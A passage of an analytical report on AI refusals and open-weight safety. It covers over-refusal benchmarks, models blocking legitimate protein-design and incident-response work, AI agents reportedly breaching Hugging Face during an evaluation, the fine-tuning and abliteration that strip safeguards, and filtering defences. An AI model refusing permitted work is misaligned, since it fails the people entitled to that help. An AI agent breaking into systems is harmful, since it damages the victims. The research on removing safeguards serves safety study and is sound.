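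XSTest soon became too easy. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) report in *OR-Bench* that Llama 3 70B could answer nearly all of it properly, and they built a larger test automatically. They had Mixtral, a model with few restrictions, write harmful prompts in ten categories and turn each one into five harmless prompts that still looked suspicious. Three other models voted on whether each result was safe, and about 80,000 prompts passed. The researchers then selected a hard set of around 1,000 prompts that at least three leading models had refused, and kept 600 harmful prompts as a check. The table gives the share of the hard set that each of several models refused.

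| Model | All topics | Self-harm | Sexual topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 69.3% | 89.8% | 32.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37.7% | 39.1% | 18.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6.0% | 17.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral Large | 9.7% | 14.4% | 0.0% |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 46.9% | 43.4% | 53.1% |

These figures are far higher than anyone would see in daily use, because the researchers chose prompts that models had already refused. Models released after that selection, probably including Llama 3.1, also had an advantage, because their own refusals played no part in it. But the drop from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 is too large for this advantage to explain fully.

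Among the 32 models that Cui and colleagues tested, those that refused more harmful prompts usually refused more harmless ones too (rank correlation 0.89, where 1 would mean identical rankings). This suggests that in 2024 most developers made models safer partly by making them refuse more prompts of both kinds.

### Refusal rates of current open models

Reflection also gave 100,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of messages that people had sent to a chatbot, to the 13 open models it tested. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, refusal rates ranged from 1.7 percent, for two DeepSeek models from 2026, to 4.3 percent, for gpt-oss-120b. The models redirected another 0.5 to 1.3 percent of the prompts. Reflection used a version of WildChat that leaves out toxic prompts, but some harmful ones may remain, so the true rates of over-refusal are probably lower.

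The rates are much higher for harmless requests about sensitive subjects. When people wrote such requests about subjects in Reflection's safety policy, such as fraud and weapons, Beam failed to give a proper answer to 12.3 percent of the clearly harmless ones and 29.2 percent of those in a grey area. Someone who investigates fraud for a living may therefore be refused far more often than someone who mostly asks for recipes.

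The trade-off that Cui and colleagues found is not fixed, however. In Reflection's tests, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash refused or redirected far more harmful requests than V4 Flash, but refused slightly fewer ordinary WildChat prompts (1.7 percent compared with 2.0). DeepSeek apparently made the model safer without making it more annoying in everyday use, although the WildChat figures can't rule out a rise in refusals on sensitive subjects.

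### When most refusals are mistakes

Kissane and colleagues measured average refusal rates for chat models of 90 percent on harmful requests and 3 percent on harmless ones. Suppose a model refuses at these rates and 1 request in 1,000 is harmful. Out of 100,000 requests, it would refuse 90 of the 100 harmful ones and 2,997 of the 99,900 harmless ones. About 97 percent of its refusals would be of harmless requests.

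The result depends mostly on how rare harmful requests are. If 1 request in 20 were harmful, the model would refuse 4,500 harmful requests and 2,850 harmless ones, and only 39 percent of its refusals would be mistakes. Nobody knows the real proportion for models that people run at home. The same model can look accurate to its developer but foolish to its users, because most people never send a harmful request and so every refusal they see is a mistake.

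The refusals may still be justified. In the first example, the model refuses 33 harmless requests for every harmful one. That is reasonable if the harmful request was for help with a nerve agent and the other 33 people only had to rephrase their questions, but not if it was for a cruel joke. Developers can also improve the ratio by reducing mistakes. If the model refused 0.1 percent of harmless requests instead of 3 percent, it would refuse about 100 harmless requests and 90 harmful ones.

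### Who bears the cost

The tests probably understate the problem for fiction writers. XSTest contains a few relevant questions, including one that asks for the best way to blow up a fake hospital in a film. Mistral 7B called this unethical when it had its guardrail prompt. OR-Bench covers little fiction because its designers told Mixtral not to use fictional framing. Neither test would detect a model that writes a villain's speech but makes him break down and repent, which a novelist may find as useless as a refusal. XSTest counts any direct attempt at an answer as compliance, and Reflection counts an answer that covers only part of the request.

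OR-Bench offers only indirect evidence about how models treat people with medical or sexual-health questions. Several models refused self-harm prompts more often than others, including Llama 3.1 405B, which refused 17.5 percent of them but 6.0 percent of prompts overall. Some leading models refused to describe the possible physical effects of self-inflicted injuries, which a school nurse or a worried parent might need to know. Most models in the table refused prompts on sexual topics less often than those on other topics, which suggests that people with sexual-health questions may be refused less often than the complaint implies. But a model wrote these prompts, and they may not resemble what patients ask about contraception or infections.

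Biologists have much stronger evidence that models refuse legitimate work. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models 141 protein-design prompts in sets of three. Each set describes the same task with a harmless human protein, a protein from a serious pathogen, and a toxin or a protein from an organism under tight legal control. Overall refusal rates ran from 0.1 percent for Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6 percent for Kimi K2.6, both open models. Some of those refusals may be justified, because a third of the prompts concern the most dangerous organisms and toxins, but three models refused more than half of the prompts about harmless proteins. Kimi K2.6 had refused only 2.6 percent of the ordinary prompts in Reflection's test, so a model that rarely refuses ordinary prompts can still be almost useless to biologists who design proteins.

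A refusal is also more disruptive in this kind of work because laboratories increasingly have a model run a chain of specialised programs, and Weidener and colleagues point out that a refusal at any step stops the whole chain. They also found that models that refused more often were not necessarily better at separating dangerous targets from harmless ones. Grok 4.20 was the best at this but ranked only seventh in how often it refused. The researchers reached all the models through online services, so some of the refusals they counted may have come from a provider's filter.

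### The Hugging Face breach

Security staff have the best-documented complaint. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how autonomous AI agents broke into part of the company's systems in July and left a log of more than 17,000 events. The staff wanted AI models to reconstruct what had happened, find which credentials the attackers had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. To do this, they had to submit real attack commands, but the hosted models' guardrails blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, identifies the hosted models as Claude Opus and Fable.

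The staff then ran Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2 on their own computers. They finished in hours work that usually takes days, and neither the attackers' data nor the credentials left the company. Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI (2026) announced that the incident had happened during an evaluation of its own models.

The computer scientist Andrew Ng stresses the irony in his letter *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (2026). By his account, a closed model carried out the attack, other closed models failed to help because of their guardrails, and an open model "not hobbled by excessive guardrails" assisted the defence. Ng wants models to refuse some requests, such as those for detailed directions to harm people. But he compares a model to a hammer, and thinks responsible use matters more than attempts to make the tool safe.

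Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini (*Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, 2026) that defenders can't have tools "refusing to examine malicious payloads" in the middle of an attack. Delangue and Ng both have reasons to draw a broad lesson, since Delangue's business depends on open models and Ng's letter is an appeal to defend them against lobbying. Hugging Face is more modest in its own disclosure. It advises defenders to have a capable local model ready before an attack, and adds that the case is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

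The case is a good argument for open weights but a weak argument against safety training. GLM-5.2 seems to be safety-trained, since it refused or redirected 71.7 percent of harmful hacking requests in Reflection's tests, and Hugging Face doesn't mention altering it. So a model that refuses most requests for help with an attack can still read the log of one.

The accounts also differ on what stopped the hosted models. Ng writes that the model refused, while Hugging Face says that the providers' guardrails blocked the requests, which suggests a separate filter. Such filters can account for most of a hosted model's refusals. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that on OR-Bench's hard set, the provider's filter stopped 17.4 percent of prompts to Claude Opus 5, and the model itself refused another 6.2 percent. People who have used only hosted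 models may therefore blame safety training for refusals that come from the provider's filter, which downloaded models don't have.

### Why preference training narrows a model's answers

The complaint about flat writing is usually about post-training as a whole. *Generative AI mode collapse*, an essay on gwern.net, says that training on human preferences makes a model's outputs "start to sound the same", and that some models refuse to write poems that don't rhyme. No developer would consider unrhymed verse dangerous, so that refusal must come from something other than safety training.

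A formula shows how preference training can have this effect. Developers want answers that score highly with the reward model, but they also want the language model to stay close to its earlier behaviour. They therefore train it to maximise

average reward − β × (distance from the base model)

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones. The number β sets how heavily the training penalises that movement. At the best balance, shifting a little probability from one answer to another no longer helps. This happens when reward − β × log(new probability / base probability) is the same for every answer, and it follows that

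new probability ∝ base probability × exp(reward / β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the last step is to divide the results by their sum to make them add up to 1. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) gives the same solution, although its β is the inverse of this one. The "base" in the formula is the model that preference training starts from, which has often already been through supervised fine-tuning.

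Suppose a model has three possible answers with base probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Base model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| After training, β = 1 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| After training, β = 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| After training, β = 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

With β at 1, the model's most likely output changes, but its outputs remain nearly as varied as before. As β falls, the penalty weakens and most of the variety disappears. If two openings for a story start out equally likely and the reward model scores one just 0.1 higher, a β of 0.05 gives that opening a probability of 88 percent. Annotators who mildly prefer cheerful endings could therefore produce a model that writes almost no other kind.

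The formula makes any rewarded behavior more likely, whether that is refusing harmful requests or writing pleasant prose. Removing the reward for refusals would leave the reward for pleasant prose in place.

### Measurements of lost variety

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023), the best-known early study, compared models after supervised fine-tuning with models that had also been through reinforcement learning from human feedback. The researchers generated 16 answers to each of 500 prompts and measured how much the answers differed in wording, meaning and logic. Reinforcement learning made the models better at handling unfamiliar kinds of input, but it also made their answers to the same prompt much more alike. On some measures, answers to different prompts became more alike too.

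In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) compared the base version of Llama 3.1 with four post-trained versions on tasks where being predictable is a handicap. Asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the post-trained models strongly favoured 7. In a game of hide-and-seek against an opponent that could see the model's probabilities, the 70-billion-parameter base model won 75.5 percent of rounds, and Meta's post-trained version won 31.0 percent.

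West and Potts also had people judge four-line poems on coffee, sleep, the weather and smartphones. The base model won on originality for all four subjects, but it never won on pleasantness, and the judges preferred its poems overall on only one subject. The test was small, with five poems per model on each subject, but it suggests that preference training gave most people what they liked. A reader who values originality more than pleasantness may reasonably feel that the training made the model worse.

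*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) tracks the loss of variety at each training stage using Olmo 3's published checkpoints. It measures how much 16 answers to the same prompt differ in meaning, averaged over 15 tasks. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| Version of Olmo 3 | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference optimization | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
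|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

Think, which reasons before answering, lost most of its variety in supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training. Karouzos and colleagues link this to the fine-tuning data, in which all of the example answers came from two other models. Instruct was trained on a wider range of sources and lost less at that stage. A third group of models went straight to reinforcement learning, without supervised fine-tuning or preference optimization, and kept 93 percent of the base model's variety, so training a model further doesn't always greatly reduce its variety.

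Some of the lost variety was not worth having, because a base model's answers differ partly by being wrong in different ways. When the researchers compared only correct answers, 38 percent of the drop remained on one set of programming problems and 83 percent remained on a test of following precise instructions. In creative writing, Think and Instruct lost 63 percent of the base model's variety, but another model judged their stories better than the base model's more than 97 percent of the time. The lost variety matters much more to a writer who wants 16 different ideas than to one who wants a single decent draft.

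Post-training can also damage calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. When a well-calibrated model gives answers a 70 percent probability, about 70 percent of them are right. The review *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) says that pretrained models are often well calibrated and that training on human feedback may spoil this. A possible reason is that, in the formula, a higher reward raises an answer's probability whether or not the answer is more likely to be true. The model whose survey answers approved of Joe Biden more than 99 percent of the time may be an example. Models released since the review may behave differently.

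### How much of this is safety training?

None of these studies separates safety training from the rest of post-training, but several show that a model can lose variety without safety training. Kirk and colleagues trained some of their models only to summarise Reddit posts, with rewards based on which summaries people preferred, so the training did not reward refusals.

Dierking and colleagues looked more directly at whether refusal is the obstacle. They trained models to favour one side of everyday dilemmas about cultural values, such as individual freedom against loyalty to the group. The models soon took that side by default, and with more training they became worse at taking the other side even when told to. In most of these failures, the model could no longer recognise which answer fitted the view it was supposed to take. Only a small share were cases where it recognised the right answer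 but didn't give it, so removing the model's willingness to refuse would not have helped much. A little extra training in recognising the two views restored much of the lost ability.

The training in that experiment was deliberately one-sided, so the result may not apply to an ordinary assistant. A direct test would be to post-train two copies of one base model on the same data, leaving out the safety examples for one copy, and compare how varied their stories are. Meta's experiment with different amounts of safety data in Llama 2 came close, but it measured helpfulness, which doesn't show whether a model keeps telling the same story.

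Safety training might still reduce the variety of a model's writing. A model that learns to avoid violence and despair has fewer plots to choose from, and it could also avoid them in requests where nobody wanted it to. But the evidence gives little reason to expect an uncensored model to write with much more variety than the assistant it was made from. A novelist who switches to one would probably get a killer's monologue without objections, but in much the same voice as before.

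### Remedies for sameness

Users can't easily undo this loss themselves. Karouzos and colleagues cite research showing that raising a model's temperature, which makes it choose unlikely words more often, can't restore variety lost in training. When they turned off Think's step-by-step reasoning, its answers got worse on many tasks and were no more varied overall.

Developers have more options, such as taking example answers from many sources instead of two, or using versions of preference training that reward variety as well as quality. Dierking and colleagues propose that the developer decide how often each point of view should appear in a model's answers to contested questions, then train the model to earn the highest reward it can while keeping to those proportions. In their experiments, this moved the model closer to the chosen mix while still raising its reward on a separate quality.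 Someone has to choose the proportions, which brings back the argument over whose values a model should have.

For a user who wants variety now, a base model is the more promising choice, but they will have to write half the scene to get it started. West and Potts are more cautious about recommending base models than their title might suggest. They value what these models can do, but say that only safe systems should be released to the general public.

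## Whether safety training lasts once weights are public

Safety training on an open model lasts only until someone decides to remove it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, warns in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* that people can undo the safeguards in such models "quickly and cheaply".

Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) had already reported this for Llama 2's chat model and for GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 was closed, but OpenAI let customers fine-tune it, and the researchers undid many of its safeguards for less than a dollar. The brief therefore advised policymakers to focus more on how people use models than on whether the weights are open.

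Even training on harmless data can weaken refusals. When the same researchers trained models on popular datasets with nothing harmful in them, the models answered more harmful requests than before, although the effect was smaller. A company that trains an open model on its own customer-service records could weaken the model's refusals and not notice unless it repeats the safety tests.

The likely reason is that safety training changes how a model uses its knowledge more than it changes the knowledge itself. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining and that this knowledge is hard to remove later. For example, a model that has learned to refuse questions about explosives still has whatever it learned about them.

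Removing a model's safety training can make it perform measurably worse, and removal gets harder as models get larger, according to CTC Sentinel (2026), a counterterrorism journal from West Point. But the journal also reports that people have stripped large open models of their guardrails within days of release.

### How many uncensored models there are

Most people who want an uncensored model can download one that someone else has made. In May 2026, NPR reported that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 "abliterated" models, up from about 600 in 2024. Abliteration is one way of removing refusals, so the figure leaves out models uncensored by other methods.

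In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) searched Hugging Face for language models with words such as "uncensored", "unsafe" or "roleplay" in their names, labels or descriptions. By September 2025 the search found 8,608 listings from 1,303 accounts. Sokhansanj then tested 20 of these models and five unaltered ones on unsafe requests, using another language model to judge the answers. The altered models complied with 74.1 percent of the requests on average, and the unaltered ones with 18.8 percent.

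The 74.1 percent therefore describes 20 models, not 8,608, and their individual results ranged from 35 to 96 percent. The least compliant of them refused more often than one of the unaltered models, a DeepSeek model that complied with 41 percent of requests. Some requests counted as unsafe mainly under Chinese rules on political content, so compliance didn't always mean helping with something most people would call harmful.

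A few accounts dominate the supply. Five of them received 60.6 percent of the downloads that Sokhansanj could trace. (The abstract attributes this share to the top 5 percent of accounts, and *Uncensored Open-weight Models* misreports it as a share of the models.)

*Consiglieres in the Shadow*, the cybercrime study, identified its 11,598 uncensored models by inference. The study collected 17,104 candidates, mapped which earlier models and datasets each one came from, and trained a program to predict from these links which models were uncensored. For example, a model trained on a dataset of harmful answers probably refuses very little. The researchers tested 84 of the models the program picked out, which answered 69 percent of harmful prompts, compared with 23 percent for a group of censored models.

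This method also counts models that nobody has altered. The study classifies a model as uncensored if it lacks safeguards, whether or not it ever had any, so the list includes Mistral 7B and EleutherAI's early base models. It also includes R1 1776, which Perplexity made to remove Chinese censorship. Seven releases from Mistral AI and EleutherAI account for about 73 million of the study's roughly 179 million downloads, or about 40 percent. The total is therefore a poor measure of demand for models with their refusals removed.

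*Uncensored Open-weight Models*, by the company 10a Labs, covers January 2024 to early March 2026 and counts 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 compressed copies, which are smaller files that run on ordinary computers. The counts come from 17,727 search results that GPT-5 sorted, and nobody checked the sorting by hand. Three accounts made 52 percent of the copies. One of those accounts has since disappeared from Hugging Face, but according to the study other copies of its models remain in circulation. The number of new originals rose from about 89 a month before Weidmann released Heretic in November 2025 to about 338 a month afterwards.

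| Source | Count | What it includes | Data up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Consiglieres in the Shadow* | 11,598 | Models inferred to lack safeguards, including some base models | July 2025 |
| Sokhansanj | 8,608 | Listings that matched search words, including copies | September 2025 |
| *Uncensored Open-weight Models* | 3,471 | Originals only; 12,360 with copies, merged models and datasets | March 2026 |
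| NPR | Over 6,000 | Listings with the label "abliterated" | May 2026 |

The counts differ mostly because they measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show a trend. For example, including copies more than triples the 10a Labs figure. NPR's comparison is better evidence of growth because it uses the same label at both dates, but some of the increase may come from people switching from older techniques to the one the label names.

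### Why downloads don't show use

None of these studies shows how many people use uncensored models. Hugging Face reports downloads per listing, not per person, and Sokhansanj points out that someone who runs a model on a fresh rented computer may have to download it again. The counts can also be too low, since a company can download a model once and offer it to thousands of customers. After a download, nobody can tell whether the owner uses the model every day or deletes it after an hour.

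Download counts give a rough sense of proportion. Sokhansanj's 8,608 listings had 43.1 million recorded downloads in total, only about 12% more than the 38.4 million for a single popular Qwen model with its safety training intact.

The applications that run on uncensored models give a little more evidence of what people use the models for. Of the 1,643 that 10a Labs found on GitHub, GPT-5 classified 25 percent as explicitly malicious, such as tools for fraud or writing malware. The rest could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes, and the largest group was general chatbots. Together, the applications had about 11,600 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like. That is an average of about seven each, so most probably have few users.

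### Three conclusions from the same fact

Some objectors conclude that developers should publish open models without safety training because it is pointless. They argue that anyone with a harmful purpose will download an uncensored copy, so only honest users have to put up with the refusals. The counts support the claim that uncensored copies are easy to find. But the argument depends on everyone with a harmful purpose making the effort to get one, and it leaves out users in crisis, who probably aren't comparing versions of a model.

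Others conclude that developers shouldn't publish the weights of dangerous models at all. In CTC Sentinel, Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, calls open release "potentially catastrophically irreversible", because the guardrails are probably removable and nobody can recall the copies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns that some models might enable "acute forms of misuse" if developers released them openly, even with safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute lists keeping high-risk models closed as one option among several. None of them argues that every open model is too dangerous to publish. Removable safeguards don't show this by themselves, because removing a model's refusals matters much less if the model lacks dangerous knowledge.

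A third group argues that a removable safeguard still stops people who won't take the trouble to get around it. The UK AI Security Institute thinks the content filters that some developers publish alongside open models help against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, even though users can trivially disable them. The same should be true of safety training, which usually takes more effort to remove than a separate filter. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), which opposes restricting access to open models, also accepts that guardrails are removable but values software safeguards as one of several layers of protection.

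Friction will generally do more against common harms than against rare disasters, because the people it stops are the least likely to cause a disaster. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 100 people want to misuse a model, and refusals put off the 90 who are least determined. If each of the 90 would have sent 10 scam emails and each of the other 10 sends 100, the refusals cut the total from 1,900 to 1,000. Now suppose the same people want to carry out a mass killing. If each of the 90 would have had a 1 in 10,000 chance of success and each of the other 10 has a 1 in 100 chance, the refusals reduce the chance of at least one success only from 10.4 to 9.6 percent.

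The friction argument is therefore compatible with withholding a very dangerous model. A developer could reasonably publish a small model with safety training, to reduce scams and protect users in crisis, and withhold any model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

### What evidence would separate them

The best evidence would show what people do after a refusal. Researchers could give volunteers a safety-trained open model and a task that it refuses but that is harmless in the experiment, then record how many give up, use a search engine or download an uncensored copy. If nearly everyone found a copy within minutes, the argument that the training is pointless would be much stronger. Volunteers may not behave like fraudsters or abusive former partners, though, and police records can't replace the experiment because they leave out people who gave up.

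Changes in how easy uncensored models are to use offer some indirect evidence. 10a Labs found that developers created about 30 applications a month with such models in mid-2024 and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. Growth sped up in mid-2025, around the time a popular program for running local models made them easier to install, and months before Heretic increased the supply of models. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* concludes that the number of applications follows ease of use more than the number of models available.

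If that is right, small inconveniences do affect what people do, as the friction argument assumes, but friction is also getting weaker because the inconveniences are disappearing. The evidence is only a coincidence in timing, and it concerns people who write software, who may respond differently from people who want to commit a crime.

Deciding whether to withhold a model requires knowing what it can do once somebody has removed its safeguards, and how much that adds to what is already available. A developer can test the first of these before release by altering its own model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open model whose developer had reported such a test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the real-world effectiveness of technical protections for open models a "key evidence gap".

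For everyday harms, the friction argument currently seems the most convincing of the three. It holds if some people give up after a refusal, while the claim that the training is pointless is true only if almost nobody does. But nobody knows how many people give up, so the argument can't justify a model that constantly refuses harmless requests.

### Training that resists tampering

Researchers have tried to make safety training harder to remove. They often measure resistance in training steps, each of which adjusts the model's parameters slightly using a small batch of examples. According to Casper and colleagues, the inventors of these methods often report that a model withstands training on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but when other researchers test the methods, the best ones fail after several hundred steps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research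 Priorities* repeats that estimate. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

Independent tests again gave poor results in 2026. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open models, including five with added defences. They could make every model comply with harmful requests while keeping most of its general ability. Hossain says in the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* that today's defences "don't yet appear strong enough" to guarantee that a model stays safe after release.

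Withstanding more fine-tuning steps might not help much either. Casper and colleagues point out that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, and they say it isn't clear that developers can build in enough resistance to create a meaningful barrier. Even a weak defence may slow a casual user, but it does very little once one skilled person has removed it and shared the modified model for everyone else to download.

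### Keeping knowledge out of the base model

Data filtering instead removes dangerous material from the pretraining data, so the model has no such knowledge to reveal once its refusals are gone. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this on knowledge related to biological weapons in *Deep Ignorance*, a collaboration among EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford.

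The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one model on all the data. For the others, a program flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list associated with dangerous biology, such as "pathogen". The stricter filter removed every flagged document, or 8.42 percent of documents in the main part of pretraining and 9.36 percent in the final stage. A milder filter used a second program to check the flagged documents in the final stage and restore those that looked harmless, which lowered the share removed at that stage to 4.96 percent. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing used for training.

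O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with questions on harmless biology related to weapons, such as how viruses change and how researchers modify them. They did not test whether the models could help anyone make a weapon. They also dropped questions that other models could answer from the multiple-choice options alone. This was a problem with the original test, on which a model could score 46 percent just by choosing the longest answer.

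The filtered models did no better than chance on the version of the test that hid the options, and their general abilities outside biology did not measurably suffer. The researchers then trained the models on the missing subject for up to 10,000 steps, using about 300 million tokens, and the models still substantially resisted learning it. That was more than ten times as much training as the defences added after pretraining could withstand. Training on unrelated encyclopedia articles didn't bring the knowledge back either, though it quickly undid one of those defences.

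These results are much better than anyone has had with safety training alone, but they come from small models that the researchers stopped training early and never turned into assistants. The filtered models could also still use information in their prompts, and when the researchers supplied the summary of a relevant paper, the models answered questions about it well. Adding a second defence helped with this, but no combination of defences withstood every attack.

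Whether 10,000 steps is a serious obstacle depends on the attacker. O'Brien and colleagues needed about 17 hours on two powerful processors, which a determined person could rent. They think good training material would be harder to get. The collection they used and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and the collection contained only harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. They admit nobody knows how good an attacker's material would have to be.

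### Which harms filtering can prevent

Filtering pretraining data works for knowledge but apparently not for bad behaviour. Li and colleagues found that toxic text in pretraining made toxicity easier to remove later, which seems to contradict *Deep Ignorance*. O'Brien and colleagues suggest the results differ because the filters remove different things. Precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, so a model that never sees those documents can't easily work the facts out. Insulting someone or agreeing to help with a crime requires no such facts, and a model can learn to do either from almost any kind of text.

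Filtering pretraining data can't replace safety training, because a model that knows nothing about dangerous viruses can still write a scam email or encourage a user in crisis to harm themselves. Filtering also may not work for every kind of knowledge. Casper and colleagues conclude that it gives lasting protection when developers remove a whole field of science or engineering, but not when they remove a narrower topic. They also cite a study in which one form of filtering had no effect on gpt-oss. Several large companies say they filter their pretraining data, but they publish too little detail for outsiders to tell how well it works.

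Two newer studies suggest that filtering could become stronger. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, so the rest of a mostly harmless page could stay in the data. They tested the method by removing medical knowledge, and filtering had a larger effect on larger models. For their largest models, they report a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown", meaning roughly that a filtered model learned as much medicine as an unfiltered one trained with 1/7,000 of the compute.

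In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) alternated ordinary pretraining on filtered data with training the model to get worse at predicting medical text. A 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone. Both studies used medicine as a convenient stand-in, and neither shows that the same would happen with weapons knowledge in a model as large as the best open ones.

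### No unfiltered version to restore

Filtering the pretraining data makes the base model itself part of the dispute, because no version of the model ever learns what the developer removed. Users can't recover that knowledge by uncensoring the model or by building a new assistant from the base version. They would have to collect the missing material and train the model on it.

This makes filtering a bigger problem than refusals for people who want an unmodified base model. Even a base model with no instruction data or safety training would reflect the developer's decision about what it should know. Ball and Hackemann warn that a government could filter out politically sensitive facts in the same way.

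O'Brien and colleagues published their unfiltered model alongside the filtered ones. They could do this because all their models were weaker than existing open models of the same size. A company that filtered a powerful model for safety would defeat the purpose by publishing an unfiltered version. As a precaution, the researchers also withheld the documents their filter removed. Withholding them is sensible for biology, but it makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the filter removed too much.

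The main objection to filtering is that legitimate users need some of the same knowledge. The medical experiments show how much a doctor could lose if a filter were too broad, though nobody is proposing to remove medicine from public models. Even a narrow filter affects some useful work. The biology test in *Deep Ignorance* includes questions about viral vectors, which medical researchers use to carry genes into cells. A biologist can get around a model's refusals by switching to an uncensored copy, but that copy would still lack the knowledge that was filtered out.

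The objection is even stronger for computer security, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Casper and colleagues leave open whether filtering can separate what attackers need from what defenders need. A local model that had never learned about such attacks might have been no more useful to the staff who investigated the Hugging Face break-in than the hosted models that blocked their requests.

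Defenders of filtering may reply that professionals can supply the missing information. A virologist can give the model the relevant papers, and the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* used such material well. This ability limits filtering as a protection, but it also means that filtering hinders legitimate users less. It probably doesn't remove the problem, because human experts are better than beginners at finding and judging papers in their field, and the same may be true of models. Casper and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, nobody has tested this directly in large models.

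Filtering training data seems easiest to justify when the dangerous knowledge is narrow and the few people who need it can get it elsewhere. It is much harder to justify for all of medicine or computer security. Developers who filter should tell users which subjects they filtered, because a model that never learned a subject may give a confident wrong answer, whereas a refusal at least shows users that information is being withheld.

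## How much harm unguarded open models add, and the release rules proposed

Whether a developer should withhold a model depends partly on its marginal risk, meaning the harm it would add beyond what existing tools and information allow. A model that explains how to pick a lock adds almost no harm, because plenty of videos explain it too.

### Estimating marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed six steps for estimating marginal risk. They worked through the steps for automated searches for software flaws:

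1. Name the threat and the people behind it. Lone hackers, small groups or states could have a model look for flaws in software and then attack through them.
2. Estimate the risk without open models. Attackers already had an advantage, because they need only one flaw while defenders have to deal with all of them. They also had automated tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program strange inputs until something breaks.
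3. List the existing defences. Companies layer their security so that a single flaw isn't enough, scan their own software and pay outsiders who report flaws.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no attacker who had succeeded with one. Sellers on the dark web advertised AI tools for finding flaws, but it was unclear whether these ran on open models.
5. Ask how easily defenders can adapt. Language models had already improved a popular fuzzer, and Google was using them to explain what malicious files do.
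6. State the assumptions. The estimate assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, that they would invest in using them, and that stronger models would not upset the balance between attack and defence.

They concluded that the marginal risk was low in early 2024. Closed models weren't obviously safer for this purpose either, because a defender's search for flaws looks much like an attacker's, even to a company that can watch what customers do with its hosted model.

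Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven published studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. The four on cyberattacks, disinformation, biological weapons and spear phishing (scam messages written for a particular person) gave no evidence that open models added to the risk. The other three gave at least some evidence, and covered voice-cloning scams, sexual images of adults and sexual images of children. These harms come mostly from audio and image generators rather than language models.

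Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that an incomplete study may still be right about the danger. Several of them worked for organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta, EleutherAI and Hugging Face. But their main finding, that the research was too weak to settle the matter, didn't favour either side.

### The choice of baseline

An estimate of marginal risk depends on the baseline, meaning the situation without the new model. In an invented example, criminals break into 100 companies a year with ordinary tools, 120 when they can also misuse hosted models, and 150 once a strong open model is available. AI adds 50 break-ins compared with ordinary tools alone, but the open model adds only 30 of those, because criminals could already misuse the hosted models. Kapoor and colleagues accept either baseline but warn against assuming that a closed release is safe, since the safeguards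 on hosted models also fail.

The baseline for measuring added harm also rises with each release. Suppose ten developers each publish an open model slightly better than the last, and each release leads to another 5 break-ins a year. Each developer can truthfully say that its model adds very little to what people can already download, but together the ten models add 50 break-ins a year. A fair assessment of a series of releases therefore needs a fixed baseline, such as what people could do before any of the models existed.

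Even a good estimate of marginal risk isn't enough to decide whether to release a model. Kapoor and colleagues say their method doesn't weigh the benefits of a release against its risks, count what the public loses if a developer withholds a model, or cover dangers nobody has thought of.

### Misuse on record

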